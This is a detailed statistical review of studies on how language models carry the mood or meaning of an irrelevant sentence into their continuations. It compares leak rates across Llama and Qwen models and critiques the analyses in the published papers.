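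When people read two sentences in a row, they assume that the writer put them together for a reason. "She received an angry phone call. The painting reveals" looks like the start of a story in which the call and the painting are connected. The natural way to continue is to supply the connection, such as a secret about the husband. A cheerful continuation would leave the phone call unexplained. The researchers added the first sentence as a distraction, but nothing in the prompt, including the instruction "Complete the sentence", marks it as irrelevant. On this view, a high leak rate shows that a model has learned to write coherent text, and a skilled human writer might score just as high.

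The objection is serious, and it applies most clearly to prompts like this one, where "she" links the sentences to a single character. It is less convincing for "I missed the morning bus again" followed by "The music sounded is", which most readers would struggle to turn into a story. The sentences in AEXL are even less connected, because a program drew them separately from a huge collection of web text, yet every model has a leak rate above 0.6 on that set. Chen and colleagues also found that leakage of word meanings persists when the irrelevant fact concerns a different person.

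This reply only partly answers the objection. The prompt gives a model no sign that a program paired the sentences at random. A person who saw the same prompt might also assume the sentences were related and try to connect them. Given "I lost my keys on the way here. Her passion is", someone could well write "finding things that other people lose". The carry-over counts as a fault only if it is stronger than in people's responses to the same words, or if it spoils a task in which the mood clearly doesn't belong, and the experiment tests neither condition.

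Köprü and colleagues collected no human completions. Gonen and colleagues define semantic leakage by comparison with natural text, but they measured it against a model's own control generations. They note that people show a related effect called semantic priming, in which one word influences how someone responds to the next, but leave comparing models with people to future work.

A human baseline for HEXL would be fairly cheap to collect. Ten completions of each of the 240 prompts, including the controls, would come to 2,400 short texts. The same classifier and rule could then produce a leak rate for people. If a model's rate were 0.73 and the human rate were 0.72, the model would be following ordinary writing habits, and "leakage" would be a misleading name. A human rate of 0.55 would instead mean that the model carries mood over where human writers usually don't.

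## Which models and which prompts leak most

The leak rate averages 0.71 across the twelve models on both HEXL and AEXL, with individual models ranging from 0.61 to 0.82. The table lists every rate that Köprü and colleagues published, with each base model beside its instruction-tuned version. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Model | HEXL, base | HEXL, tuned | AEXL, base | AEXL, tuned |
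|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

The smallest tuned model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, has the highest leakage rate on both test sets. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B has the lowest rate on AEXL but one of the higher rates on HEXL.

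That model is one of the three base Llama models, which leak less on AEXL than on HEXL, by 7, 11 and 13 points. The other nine models all leak more on AEXL, by 1 to 7 points, and their rates on the two sets have a correlation of 0.94 (1 would be perfect agreement). Including the base Llama models cuts the correlation to 0.26. Separating them out after seeing the figures makes the agreement among the other nine look better than it is, but the split is useful because most of the paper's conflicting conclusions involve base Llama.

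Nobody has explained why these three behave differently. The instruction "Complete the sentence" came before the HEXL prompts but apparently not before the AEXL ones, which might affect a base model. However, the base Qwen models had the same change of prompt and did not react this way.

### How large a difference has to be

A leak rate comes from a limited number of prompts, so another set of prompts of the same kind would give a somewhat different rate. The standard error estimates the typical size of that variation:

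SE = √(p(1 − p)/N)

Here *p* is the leak rate and N is the number of comparisons. At a rate of 0.71, the standard error is about 4 points for the 120 comparisons in HEXL and about 2 points for the 400 in AEXL. The difference between two models' rates has a larger standard error, about 6 points on HEXL and 3 on AEXL. By the usual rule of two standard errors, chance is an unlikely explanation only if two models differ by at least about 12 points on HEXL, or 6 to 7 on AEXL.

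Few differences on HEXL are that large. If all twelve models had the same true rate, chance would typically spread their measured rates over about 13 points, and the actual spread is 12. On AEXL, chance would produce a spread of 7 or 8 points, but the actual spread is 21, so some of the differences are real.

These estimates treat every comparison as independent, so they probably overstate the uncertainty in the differences between models. All the models continued the same prompts, so a prompt that leaks easily tends to raise every model's rate without changing the differences between them. The close agreement between the two test sets for nine models also suggests that the HEXL rates are more than noise. A paired test, prompt by prompt, would show how precise the differences are, but it requires the individual scores. The published Wilcoxon tests can't replace it because each one covers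 a single model.

### Model size

According to the abstract, expression leakage falls as models grow within the same family. The table covers eight cases (two families, base and tuned versions of each, and two test sets), and in seven of them the rate falls with every increase in size. The exception is base Llama on HEXL, where the rate goes from 0.73 to 0.75 to 0.74.

Leakage falls much more with model size in tuned models than in base models. On AEXL, it drops by 14 points from the smallest tuned Llama model to the largest and by 13 points for tuned Qwen, each about four standard errors. The base models drop by only 5 points in each family, which could be chance in either family alone. The average drop across all four groups is 9 points, with a standard error of about 1.6, so the general claim holds on AEXL. On HEXL, the average drop is 6 points with a standard error of 3, which is weaker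 support.

The paper says that leakage in the Llama-3.2 family fell by 16 points as the parameter count grew eightfold, but the largest drop between any two Llama models in the table is 14 points on AEXL and 8 on HEXL. The eight-billion-parameter model also belongs to the earlier 3.1 release, so its training may differ from that of the smaller models in ways unrelated to size. The Qwen results avoid this problem because all three sizes come from the same release.

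Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, found a similar difference between base and tuned models using repeated words. They asked models to classify nouns as living or nonliving. Each noun appeared four times, with other nouns in between, and they measured how much more strongly a model favoured the correct answer by the fourth time. In base Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, repetition helped about equally at every size. In the tuned versions it helped less as the models grew, and in the largest it weakened the preference for the correct answer. Earlier text therefore influenced the larger tuned models less, as in the leakage results. But a repeated noun is part of the task, so this doesn't show that larger models are better at ignoring an irrelevant mood.

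The paper's p-values also fit poorly with its claim about model size. For base Llama on AEXL, the leak rate falls from 0.66 to 0.64 to 0.61 as the models grow, but the p-values shrink sharply, from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻³². Since the Wilcoxon test also ranks changes by magnitude, this suggests that the larger base models shift less often but more strongly when they do.

The p-value for the largest base model is hard to believe. A leak rate of 0.61 over 400 comparisons means about 244 rises and 156 falls. With those counts, the smallest p-value the Wilcoxon test could give is about 10⁻³³, which would require every rise to be larger than every fall. The published value is 4 × 10⁻³². Either nearly all the rises were larger than nearly all the falls, the table contains a mistake, or the test did not use 400 comparisons. If the p-value is right, this model may have some of the strongest leaks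 even though it has the lowest leak rate of the base models.

### Llama and Qwen

Köprü and colleagues report that Qwen leaks less than Llama at comparable sizes. The two families share only one size, three billion parameters. The next closest match compares Qwen at 1.5 billion with Llama at one billion, which slightly favours Qwen if larger models leak less.

| Comparison | HEXL | AEXL |
|---|---|---|
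| Base, 3B and 3B | Qwen lower by 7 | Qwen higher by 7 |
| Base, 1.5B and 1B | Qwen lower by 3 | Qwen higher by 7 |
| Tuned, 3B and 3B | equal | Qwen lower by 3 |
| Tuned, 1.5B and 1B | equal | Qwen lower by 5 |

Qwen leaks less than Llama in four of the eight comparisons, the same amount in two and more in two. Only the two differences in which Qwen leaks more pass the two-standard-error rule, and they barely do. The claim that Qwen leaks less fits the base models on HEXL, where chance could explain the gap, but is wrong for the same models on AEXL. A safer conclusion is that base Llama leaks unusually little on AEXL, for unknown reasons, and that the tuned models of the two families are hard to tell apart.

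### Instruction tuning

The paper draws opposite conclusions about whether instruction tuning reduces leakage. It first says that instruct models are "more capable to disregard the irrelevant expression", citing Llama-3.2-3B, whose leakage rate on HEXL falls from 0.75 to 0.67 with tuning. It later says that tuned models generally leak more than their base versions, citing Qwen2.5-0.5B, whose rate on AEXL rises from 0.76 to 0.82.

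On AEXL, five of the six tuned models leak more than their base versions, and leakage rises by an average of 5.5 points across all six. On HEXL, three leak less, two leak more and one is unchanged, for an average fall of 2 points. With only six pairs, the standard error of these averages is a little over 1 point on AEXL and a little over 2 on HEXL. The rise on AEXL is therefore probably real for these models, but the fall on HEXL may be due to chance.

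Splitting the pairs by model family explains more than splitting them by test set. In Qwen, tuning changes the leakage rate by between −2 and +6 points, and the rate rises for roughly the same model sizes on both test sets. In Llama, tuning changes the rate by 0, −8 and −9 points on HEXL, from the smallest model to the largest, but by +14, +8 and +5 on AEXL. The contradiction between the test sets comes almost entirely from Llama, and it could reflect a peculiarity of the base models as easily as an effect of tuning.

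The researchers suggest that tuned models leak less because they understand the inserted expression better, but elsewhere they suggest that tuning may make a model more sensitive to it. They tested neither idea. A simpler possibility is that the prompt format affected the results. Without an instruction, a tuned model may treat an AEXL prompt as a user's message that mentions something awful and breaks off mid-sentence. If the model replied with sympathy, its first sentence would be negative, and the classifier would count that as leakage even though the model never continued the opening. The paper doesn't say whether the researchers used the chat format that tuned models are trained on. Reading a sample of the continuations would quickly show whether the models were replying to the prompts instead of continuing them.

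Ren and Wang's second experiment fits the first of the two conclusions better. Their models had to supply the last word of a sentence, such as "James had to see his doctor about his", after seeing that word in other sentences. Exposure made the word more likely in every model, but the effect was smaller in all eight tuned models than in any of the seven base models. The effect also weakened as more unrelated sentences came in between, but only in the tuned models. Köprü and colleagues always put the inserted sentence immediately before the opening. If mood behaves like repeated words, which nobody has checked, a tuned model would leak most with the sentence in that position, and less in a longer prompt with the bad news several paragraphs back.

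### Negative and positive sentences

Köprü and colleagues report that negative insertions leak more than positive ones, particularly in base models. Their evidence is a chart comparing models of the same size. They don't identify its test set in the caption or the text, but it is probably HEXL, since they turn to AEXL only afterwards. They also don't give the size of the gap in the text, and their main table combines the two sentiments.

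If the chart does cover HEXL, each bar is based on 60 comparisons and has a standard error of about 6 points. A gap between negative and positive in one model would then need to be about 16 points to be distinguishable from chance. A gap in the same direction across several models is better evidence than a gap in any one model, but the models share their prompts, so a few unusual sentences could shift all their results the same way.

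The paper offers several explanations, all untested. Negative sentences may carry stronger cues that match patterns in the training text more closely, or positive sentences may be more diffuse and not steer the model towards any particular continuation. The researchers also suggest that negative prompts may trigger safety-related completions. This last idea fits poorly with their finding that the gap is clearest in base models, because developers usually add safety behaviour during later training, which base models lack. A negative sentence about lost keys also seems unlikely to trigger a safety response.

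The review figures given earlier don't predict the gap. In those reviews, a positive sentence raised the chance of a second positive sentence by about 38 percentage points, and a negative sentence raised the chance of a second negative one by about 33.

The gap between the negative and positive leak rates might arise because the control generations are already positive, without any special sensitivity to bad news. If the classifier already gives a control generation for "Her passion is" a positive probability of 0.95, a cheerful insertion can barely raise it, and small random differences will decide whether the comparison scores 1 or 0. This pulls the positive leak rate towards 0.5. The negative probability starts near zero, so it has much more room to rise. This should affect AEXL less, because its openings come from sentences that a classifier rated as neutral, so comparing the gap on the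 two sets would be a useful check. Differences in length between the insertions are another possible cause on AEXL.

Studies with other measures give the claim some support. Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, tested three of the same tuned models with messages such as "I just got rejected from my dream PhD program today", a version with good news, and a neutral version about receiving an email. He measured how far the news shifted the model's next-word probabilities between words like "congratulations" and words like "sorry", compared with the neutral message:

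| Model | Shift after good news | Shift after bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | +2.66 | −3.39 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | +4.79 | −3.97 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | +6.27 | −9.45 |

Bad news had a larger effect than good news in two of the three models, but the two sides of the scale are not symmetrical, because the words on the negative side include "okay", "noted" and "fine". Responding to the news is appropriate here because it is the whole subject of the message. The larger Qwen model responds more strongly to this relevant news than the smaller one, but has a lower leak rate on both of Köprü and colleagues' test sets. This could mean that the larger model is better at telling relevant emotion from irrelevant emotion, but two models and two different measures are too little evidence to establish this.

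*AMEL* (2026) measured how earlier "yes" or "no" answers in a conversation affect a model's next judgement. Compared item by item, negative histories (mostly "no") moved judgements about 1.5 times as far as positive ones (mostly "yes"). On the study's scale, the negative history moved judgements 0.113 towards "no", and the positive history moved them 0.053 towards "yes". But a balanced history, half "yes" and half "no", also moved them 0.101 towards "no". Measured from that balanced history, the negative history added almost nothing and the positive one added about 0.15. This subtraction is rough, because the three conditions may not contain the same mix of items, but it shows that the choice of baseline can reverse which side appears stronger. Köprü and colleagues compare their emotional insertions only with a bare opening.

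*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) found that models replying to emotional messages default to a professional tone, which suppresses negative emotions. This might help explain the smaller gap in tuned models. A tuned model with this default would be less likely to produce negative text after any prompt, and might carry over less emotion from a negative one.

### What kind of text the model is writing

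On average, the nine models other than base Llama leak only about 3 points more on AEXL than on HEXL, although AEXL's clear-cut insertions should carry more emotion than HEXL's minor events. The strength of the emotion may therefore matter less than expected, but the two sets also differ in the length of their insertions and the style of their openings, which could hide a larger effect.

In both sets, the model has to finish a sentence. *Prompt Sentiment* (2025) tested a wider range of tasks and found that a prompt's sentiment carries over most in creative writing, where models sometimes exaggerate it. Models tend to neutralise it in legal, financial and technical text. They softened extreme emotions in conversation, especially negative ones, but amplified negative emotions in healthcare answers. The emotion in these prompts was part of the request, so the results concern tone-matching more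 than leakage. They still suggest that rates measured on openings like "The painting reveals", which invite a story, may overstate leakage in contracts or manuals.

### Larger and newer models

All twelve models date from 2024, and the largest is small by current standards. No published study has replicated the sentiment measurement on these models or on newer or larger ones.

Three model sizes are a weak basis for predicting how much larger models leak. Tuned Llama loses 14 points on AEXL for an eightfold increase in parameters, and another loss like that would leave a model of 64 billion parameters at 0.52, with almost no leakage. But a different kind of leakage increases with size, and tests of small models alone would have missed it. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) gave models a secret word and asked them to write a story without revealing it. A guesser then had to pick which of two stories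 came from the model with that secret. Stories by models of 3 and 8 billion parameters revealed nothing, but from 12 billion upwards the guesser was right 83–84% of the time in two model families, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Several recent experiments come close to a replication. *Guilt by Association* tested four of the same Llama models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model from Google, but it measured the leakage of word meanings. *Patterns of Priming in Production* (2026) has base models complete sentences with and without a preceding sentence, as in HEXL, and pairs smaller and larger models from newer families such as Qwen3. It measures the reuse of words, meanings and grammar, so scoring its completions for sentiment would provide part of the missing replication.

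The closest evidence on current commercial models concerns advice. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) found that six of them endorsed premature decisions more strongly when the conversation conveyed distress, with an average score of 31.5 compared with 18.6 for a neutral conversation. Newer models therefore still respond to emotional context, but no one has measured whether, or how often, they carry an irrelevant mood into unrelated text.

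## Experiments on the leakage of word meanings

Köprü and colleagues adapted their test from one that Gonen and colleagues designed for word meanings. Researchers have since run the older test on models from five developers and in three languages, so its results are the closest evidence on what expression leakage might look like in untested conditions. This evidence is uneven, because some patterns also appear in the results for expression leakage, while the findings on model size conflict even among studies of word meanings.

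GPT-4o made a man who likes yellow a school bus driver, and it leaked word meanings in other prompts too. After "He likes ants", it gave his favourite food as ant-covered chocolate. In another prompt, a woman gets cold feet when it is her turn to speak and stays at home the next day with an injury. GPT-4o put the injury in her ankle. The prompt used "cold feet" only as an idiom for nerves, but the literal meaning leaked into the answer.

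### Closeness in meaning as a number

Scoring such cases automatically requires a number for how close two texts are in meaning. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, usually several hundred of them, and its training gives texts with related meanings similar lists. Each list can be pictured as an arrow. Cosine similarity then measures how nearly two arrows point the same way:

sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

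The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom line divides this sum by the lengths of the arrows, so only their direction affects the similarity. Two arrows in the same direction have a similarity of 1, and two at right angles have a similarity of 0.

Suppose the lists had only two numbers each, with (4, 3) for "koalas", (3, 4) for "eucalyptus leaves" and (0, 5) for "pizza" (all invented). Each arrow has a length of 5. The similarity of koalas to eucalyptus leaves is (12 + 12)/25, or 0.96, and the similarity of koalas to pizza is 15/25, or 0.60. If a model continues "His favorite food is" with pizza, but continues "He likes koalas. His favorite food is" with eucalyptus leaves, the second answer is closer to koalas and the pair counts as a leak. The full rule is:

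L = 1 if sim(concept, test) > sim(concept, control)
L = 0 if sim(concept, test) < sim(concept, control)
L = 0.5 if the two are equal

The concept is the irrelevant word or phrase, here "koalas". The semantic leak rate is the average of L over all the prompts, and 50% means no leakage. As in the test for mood, a small shift counts as much as a large one.

Using a control prompt with no added sentence is less of a problem here than in the mood experiments, because a random extra sentence would not generally make a model more likely to name eucalyptus as someone's favourite food.

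The leak rate depends heavily on the similarity measure. Gonen and colleagues used three: SentenceBERT, which gives each text one embedding; BERTScore, which compares the texts token by token; and a commercial embedding model from OpenAI. For the same GPT-4 continuations, the leak rate was 61.2% with SentenceBERT, 70.8% with BERTScore and 84.4% with the OpenAI embeddings. Rates from different measures therefore can't be compared directly, nor can rates from different sets of prompts.

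### Thirteen models from 2023 and 2024

Gonen and colleagues wrote 109 prompts using concepts with strong associations, drawn from colours, food, animals, songs, occupations and similar subjects. They ran three GPT models and ten Llama models, generally ten times per prompt at each of four temperatures, and kept the text up to the first full stop. Every model showed leakage on every measure, at rates from 61.2% to 85.5%. Human readers also found leakage in the two models whose output they checked.

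Developers have since replaced all thirteen models, so the individual rates are now mostly of historical interest. The comparison between base and tuned models is still more relevant, because later studies examine the same question. The table gives the rates for the Llama models in per cent, with the base model first in each cell and the tuned version second.

| Model | BERTScore | SentenceBERT | OpenAI embeddings |
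|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 66.8, 72.6 | 64.9, 71.7 | 72.8, 77.8 |
| Llama-2-13B | 70.4, 71.5 | 65.1, 65.2 | 73.6, 78.4 |
| Llama-2-70B | 71.9, 75.4 | 63.2, 66.8 | 75.9, 78.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 69.6, 78.1 | 65.9, 68.8 | 75.5, 81.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 71.6, 76.3 | 68.1, 71.2 | 75.2, 77.3 |

The tuned model leaks more in all fifteen comparisons, by about 4 points on average. The three measures score the same texts, so the fifteen comparisons come from only five pairs. If tuning made no difference, the tuned model would still leak more in all five pairs about once in 32 tries. This is decent but not overwhelming evidence that tuning increases leakage in these models.

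Gonen and colleagues suggest that tuning rewards answers that seem specific and informative, and a leaked answer is usually more specific than the alternative, as "school bus driver" is more specific than "teacher". They left this for later work to test. In *Why and how AI chatbots are leaking our own information*, Beeker quotes Terra Blevins, who worked on the study, as saying that "something about that post-training emphasizes this behavior", but little is known about the cause. Beeker also concludes that more highly developed models leaked more. The GPT results don't support that, since GPT-4 leaked less than the older GPT-3.5 by all three measures.

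Part of the effect of tuning could come from models answering the prompt instead of continuing it. When Chen and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to complete a sentence, about a third of its responses were conversational, such as "This is a trick question!" followed by a remark about what horses eat. A response that discusses the concept is close to it in meaning, so it would count as a leak. They gave Gemini a stricter instruction to supply only the missing words. The tuned models in the sentiment test may have had the same problem.

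Temperature had a clearer effect on Llama than on GPT. Llama models generally leaked more at lower temperatures and most at zero, where the model always picks the most likely token. The leaked word is therefore often the model's top choice rather than a result of random sampling. The GPT models showed no clear trend, but temperature may not work normally in them, because OpenAI's service gave varying outputs even at zero. If expression leakage in Llama follows the same pattern, lower temperatures would increase it, but nobody has tested this.

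### Other languages and longer texts

With help from native speakers, Gonen and colleagues translated the prompts into Chinese and Hebrew. They also made mixed prompts that begin in one of these languages and end in English. Human judges found that GPT-4o leaked in 70.6% to 78.4% of cases across the four settings, similar to its rate in English. When a prompt said in Chinese that someone likes koalas and continued in English with "His favorite food is", the model still answered "eucalyptus leaves". The mixed prompts suggest that meaning carries over, since the English words "koala" and "eucalyptus" never appear side by side in the prompt.

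The automatic scores were much less reliable outside English. SentenceBERT gave GPT-4o's Chinese continuations a leak rate of 48.9%, which indicates no leakage, although human readers found plenty. The researchers believe that this embedding model was trained mostly on English text. Extending the sentiment test to other languages with a classifier trained on English tweets would carry the same risk.

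They also asked GPT-4o for whole stories and recipes. A story about a child named Coral takes place in a coastal town called Seaview, with shells, crabs and dolphins. Across 23 names, the leak rate was between 60.9% and 78.7%, depending on the measure. A seaside setting for Coral is arguably a reasonable choice, but the recipes are harder to defend. For a user who wanted to cook with a blue pan, GPT-4o suggested blueberry pancakes, and for a white pan it suggested chicken Alfredo, explaining that white pans are often good for creamy dishes. Even with every mention of the coloured pan deleted from the recipes, the leak rate was 58% or 74%, depending on the measure.

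Those results show that a single irrelevant word can shape several paragraphs. The sentiment test scores only one sentence, so it is unknown whether a mood lasts that long, fades after a line or two, or builds up as the model continues from its own gloomy text.

### Smaller models

In *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, Smilga (2025) expected small models to leak less, because a model can't leak an association it hasn't learned. She tested the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. She used the 109 original prompts and 660 more about colours, made by putting 33 colours into each of 20 templates. One template describes the colour of a flowerpot and asks the model to name the flower.

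| Model | 109 prompts, BERTScore | 109 prompts, SentenceBERT | Colours, BERTScore | Colours, SentenceBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 69.3 | 77.5 | 60.7 | 61.2 |
| 1.5B | 75.2 | 79.4 | 71.8 | 69.6 |
| 3B | 83.0 | 73.9 | 77.4 | 80.3 |
| 7B | 74.8 | 80.6 | 73.4 | 66.4 |

The smallest model has the lowest rate in three of the four columns and the second lowest in the other. Among the larger models, the rates rise unevenly with size, and the 3B model leaks more than the 7B model in three columns.

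The 3B model scores high largely because it repeats words from the prompt. When a prompt described a cake with "tangerine orange" icing and asked for the colour of the candles, the model answered "tangerine orange". It did this far more than the other models, and Smilga could not explain why. The effect is strongest in templates where the answer is itself a colour, where the 3B model scores 84% to 87% and the 7B model scores 58% to 62%. In templates that mention a colour but ask for something else, such as a job, the 3B model does not stand out.

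Those job-type templates should be the fairest test of the idea that bigger models leak more associations, since repeating the colour rarely answers the question. Measured by BERTScore, leakage rises from 65% in the smallest model to 88% in the largest, but measured by SentenceBERT, it barely changes, from 71% to 70%.

Smilga also wrote 60 prompts with names and set phrases, such as one in which the model has to supply the favourite colour of a student called Ivory. In this group, contrary to the general trend, the smallest model leaks more than the largest by both measures (71% against 61%, and 71% against 65%). The overall colour rates in the table above match the average of the other two groups, so they apparently exclude these prompts, though including them would barely change the totals.

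Chance could also explain some of the differences. With 109 prompts, a rate has a standard error of about 4 points, and the 7B model beats the 0.5B model by only 5.5 points on BERTScore and 3 on SentenceBERT. The colour set is larger, but 33 versions of one template provide much less evidence than 33 independent tests would. The 7B model was also compressed to fit on the available hardware, which may have affected its answers.

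Her most useful observation is that the small models repeated themselves instead of leaking. Given a house painted charcoal black, emerald green, chestnut brown or coral orange, the 0.5B model continued "She saw a" with "tree in the yard" every time. The 7B model wrote of a ghostly figure, a shimmering hue, a squirrel on the roof and a sudden surprise. The small model avoided leakage by largely ignoring the first sentence, which isn't evidence of skill. This also pulls its rate towards 50%, because an answer that stays the same with and without the colour counts as a tie. The 7B model's answers changed with the colour but had little to do with it. A squirrel is no closer to chestnut brown than a tree is, so although sensitivity to context makes leakage possible, a changed answer isn't necessarily a leak.

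### The conflict over model size

Köprü and colleagues found that the smallest models carried over the most from an irrelevant sentence, the opposite of what would be expected if these models were the least affected by the text before the opening. Besides the expression leak rate, they calculated a semantic leak rate for all twelve models, using SentenceBERT and apparently treating the whole inserted sentence as the concept.

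| Model | HEXL, base | HEXL, tuned | AEXL, base | AEXL, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

In all eight groups, the largest model leaks less than the smallest, by 9 points on average. Leakage rises between neighbouring sizes only in Qwen on HEXL, from 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Leakage in Qwen is high at every size, as the paper says, but in the tuned Qwen models it still drops by 12 points on AEXL.

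Both studies tested the three smaller tuned Qwen models. Their results nearly agree for the 3B model, where Smilga's four rates run from 74% to 83% and Köprü and colleagues give 79% on both test sets. They differ much more for the 0.5B model, where Smilga's rates run from 61% to 78% and Köprü and colleagues give 87% and 91%. The disagreement is therefore mainly about the smallest model, and any explanation has to account for that difference.

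The prompts may explain the difference between the two studies. A model can leak the associations that Gonen and colleagues test, such as koalas with eucalyptus or pierogies with polka music, only if it has learned them, and larger models have learned more of them. A sentence such as "I walked down the hallway" has no standard association to leak, but a continuation can still become more similar to it by copying ordinary features, such as a person, the past tense or a domestic setting. If small models copy such features more readily, they would leak more from whole sentences even though they leak less from single words. Both studies could then be right, but nobody has tested this explanation, and it fits poorly with the 0.5B model's lack of response to the colour of the house.

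Other differences between the studies could also matter. Smilga allowed 10 tokens per continuation, while Köprü and colleagues allowed 128 and kept the first sentence, which leaves more room for resemblance. Smilga set the temperature to 0.5, but Köprü and colleagues report neither their temperature nor their version of SentenceBERT. On the 109 prompts, Smilga's SentenceBERT scores fall by almost 4 points between the 0.5B and 3B models while her BERTScore results rise by 14, so the choice of measure alone can reverse the trend.

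It is unclear whether leakage increases with model size. In the Llama results of Gonen and colleagues, the largest model in a family has a higher leakage rate than the smallest in seven of twelve cases and a lower rate in five, with an average increase of less than half a point. Size made no visible difference between 7 and 70 billion parameters. *Can You Keep a Secret?* found that leakage rose steeply with size, but in a task where the model was asked to hide a word while writing a story.

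Smilga published her models' continuations, and Gonen and colleagues published their prompts, so this conflict would be fairly easy to investigate. Researchers could run the twelve models of Köprü and colleagues on those prompts and score all the continuations with one measure. This would show whether the prompts or the scoring produced the conflict. Until then, the research on word meanings neither supports nor refutes the claim that larger models leak less mood.

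### Do the two kinds of leakage go together?

Köprü and colleagues report a link between semantic leakage and expression leakage. Across the twelve models, the correlation between the two rates is 0.92 on AEXL but only 0.29 on HEXL. The HEXL figure is low largely because of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has the lowest semantic leak rate on HEXL but an above-average expression leak rate. Without that model, the correlation would be 0.62.

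Even the high figure is weaker evidence of a shared cause than it looks. If both rates come from the same continuations, a model that copies heavily from the inserted sentence will score high on both. Embeddings also partly reflect tone, so a continuation that only became gloomier may count as closer in meaning to a gloomy sentence.

Tuning has a similar effect on the semantic and expression leak rates. On AEXL, the semantic leak rate is higher in five of the six tuned models than in their base versions and unchanged in the sixth, for an average rise of 7.5 points. On HEXL, it rises in two models and falls in four, with almost no change on average. The expression leak rates also rise with tuning on AEXL but not on HEXL. Gonen and colleagues' finding that tuned models leak more therefore holds only on AEXL. Because both rates show this pattern, the inconsistency is more likely to come from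 the test sets, and perhaps from the missing "Complete the sentence" instruction in AEXL, than from anything specific to emotion.

### A fact about someone else

Word meanings also leak when the irrelevant fact concerns someone else, as in the example of Henry and Michael. To establish this, Chen and colleagues wrote each of 246 concepts into three prompts:

| Version | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Same person, pronouns | He likes koalas. His favorite food is |
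| Same person, names | Henry likes koalas. Henry's favorite food is |
| Different people | Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is |

Chen and colleagues tested nine models: the base and tuned versions of two Llama models, a Qwen model and a Mistral model, all between 3 and 8 billion parameters, plus Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every model had a leak rate well above 50% even with two people, and four leaked more with two people than with one. They conclude that the presence of a concept is enough to cause leakage, whoever the concept belongs to.

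The result does not rule out a charitable explanation, that the model treats Henry and Michael as characters in the same story who are connected in some way.

Their experiment on gender stereotypes makes that reading less convincing. It compares indirect prompts, in which someone merely walks past a cosmetics store, sees a poster for a sports team or gets a spam email about knitting, with direct prompts, in which the person does something with the concept, as in "Someone shopped at a cosmetics store". Across 124 concepts that people associate with women or men, the shift towards the stereotype was 73% as large with the indirect prompts as with the direct ones.

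The researchers also measured the shift before the models wrote anything, using the probabilities that four base models gave to words such as "she" and "he" straight after the sentence. Direct involvement multiplied the odds of the stereotyped gender by about 2.2 on average, and mere presence by about 1.9. Relative to the effect of direct involvement, the effect of mere presence was weakest in Qwen, at 63% on a logarithmic scale, and strongest in Mistral, at 92%. Mere presence shifted the odds toward the stereotyped gender for 119 of the 124 concepts, so a few extreme examples can't explain the effect.

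If mood behaves the same way, bad news about one person would make what a model writes about another more negative, and an unhappy background detail in a prompt would affect the output almost as much as one about the prompt's subject. Making clear whom the emotional sentence is about would then do little to limit expression leakage.

The experiments don't test this, however. Koalas are closely associated with a few things, such as eucalyptus, and an answer that names one is easy to recognise. Sadness has no such specific associations and can attach to almost any subject, so it might leak more widely than a word's meaning, or its effect might be spread too thinly to notice. Gender is closer to sentiment because it also has only a few categories, but a guess about someone's gender still concerns a fact about that person rather than the tone of a text.

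A simple, direct test would compare three prompts that end with "Michael's garden is". The first would begin with "Michael lost his job", the second with "Henry lost his job", and the third, as a control, with neutral news about Henry. The result would need more careful interpretation than the one about koalas, because people are affected by each other's bad news but don't acquire a taste for eucalyptus from a friend. If the model described Michael's garden more sadly after Henry lost his job, that might mean only that it treated the two men as close, for example as brothers.

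## Attempts to suppress leakage by instruction

Köprü and colleagues tested whether telling a model to ignore irrelevant text stops it from picking up the mood of an irrelevant sentence. They put the instruction "Ignore any irrelevant information in user prompt that is not relevant to the request" in front of every prompt and reran both test sets on their six instruction-tuned models. The leak rate averaged 0.72 without the instruction and 0.73 with it.

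| Model | HEXL, without | HEXL, with | AEXL, without | AEXL, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

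Four of the twelve rates fell, two stayed the same and six rose. On average they rose by 1 point, with a standard error of about 1.2, so the true average change could easily be zero. These figures are hard to reconcile with a true average fall of 5 points, and even that would leave most of the leakage in place.

Only one change is too large to attribute to chance by the two-standard-error rule, and it is an increase in leakage. With the instruction, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's leakage rate on AEXL rises by 11 points, or about four standard errors. Its rate on HEXL doesn't change, and nobody has explained the difference.

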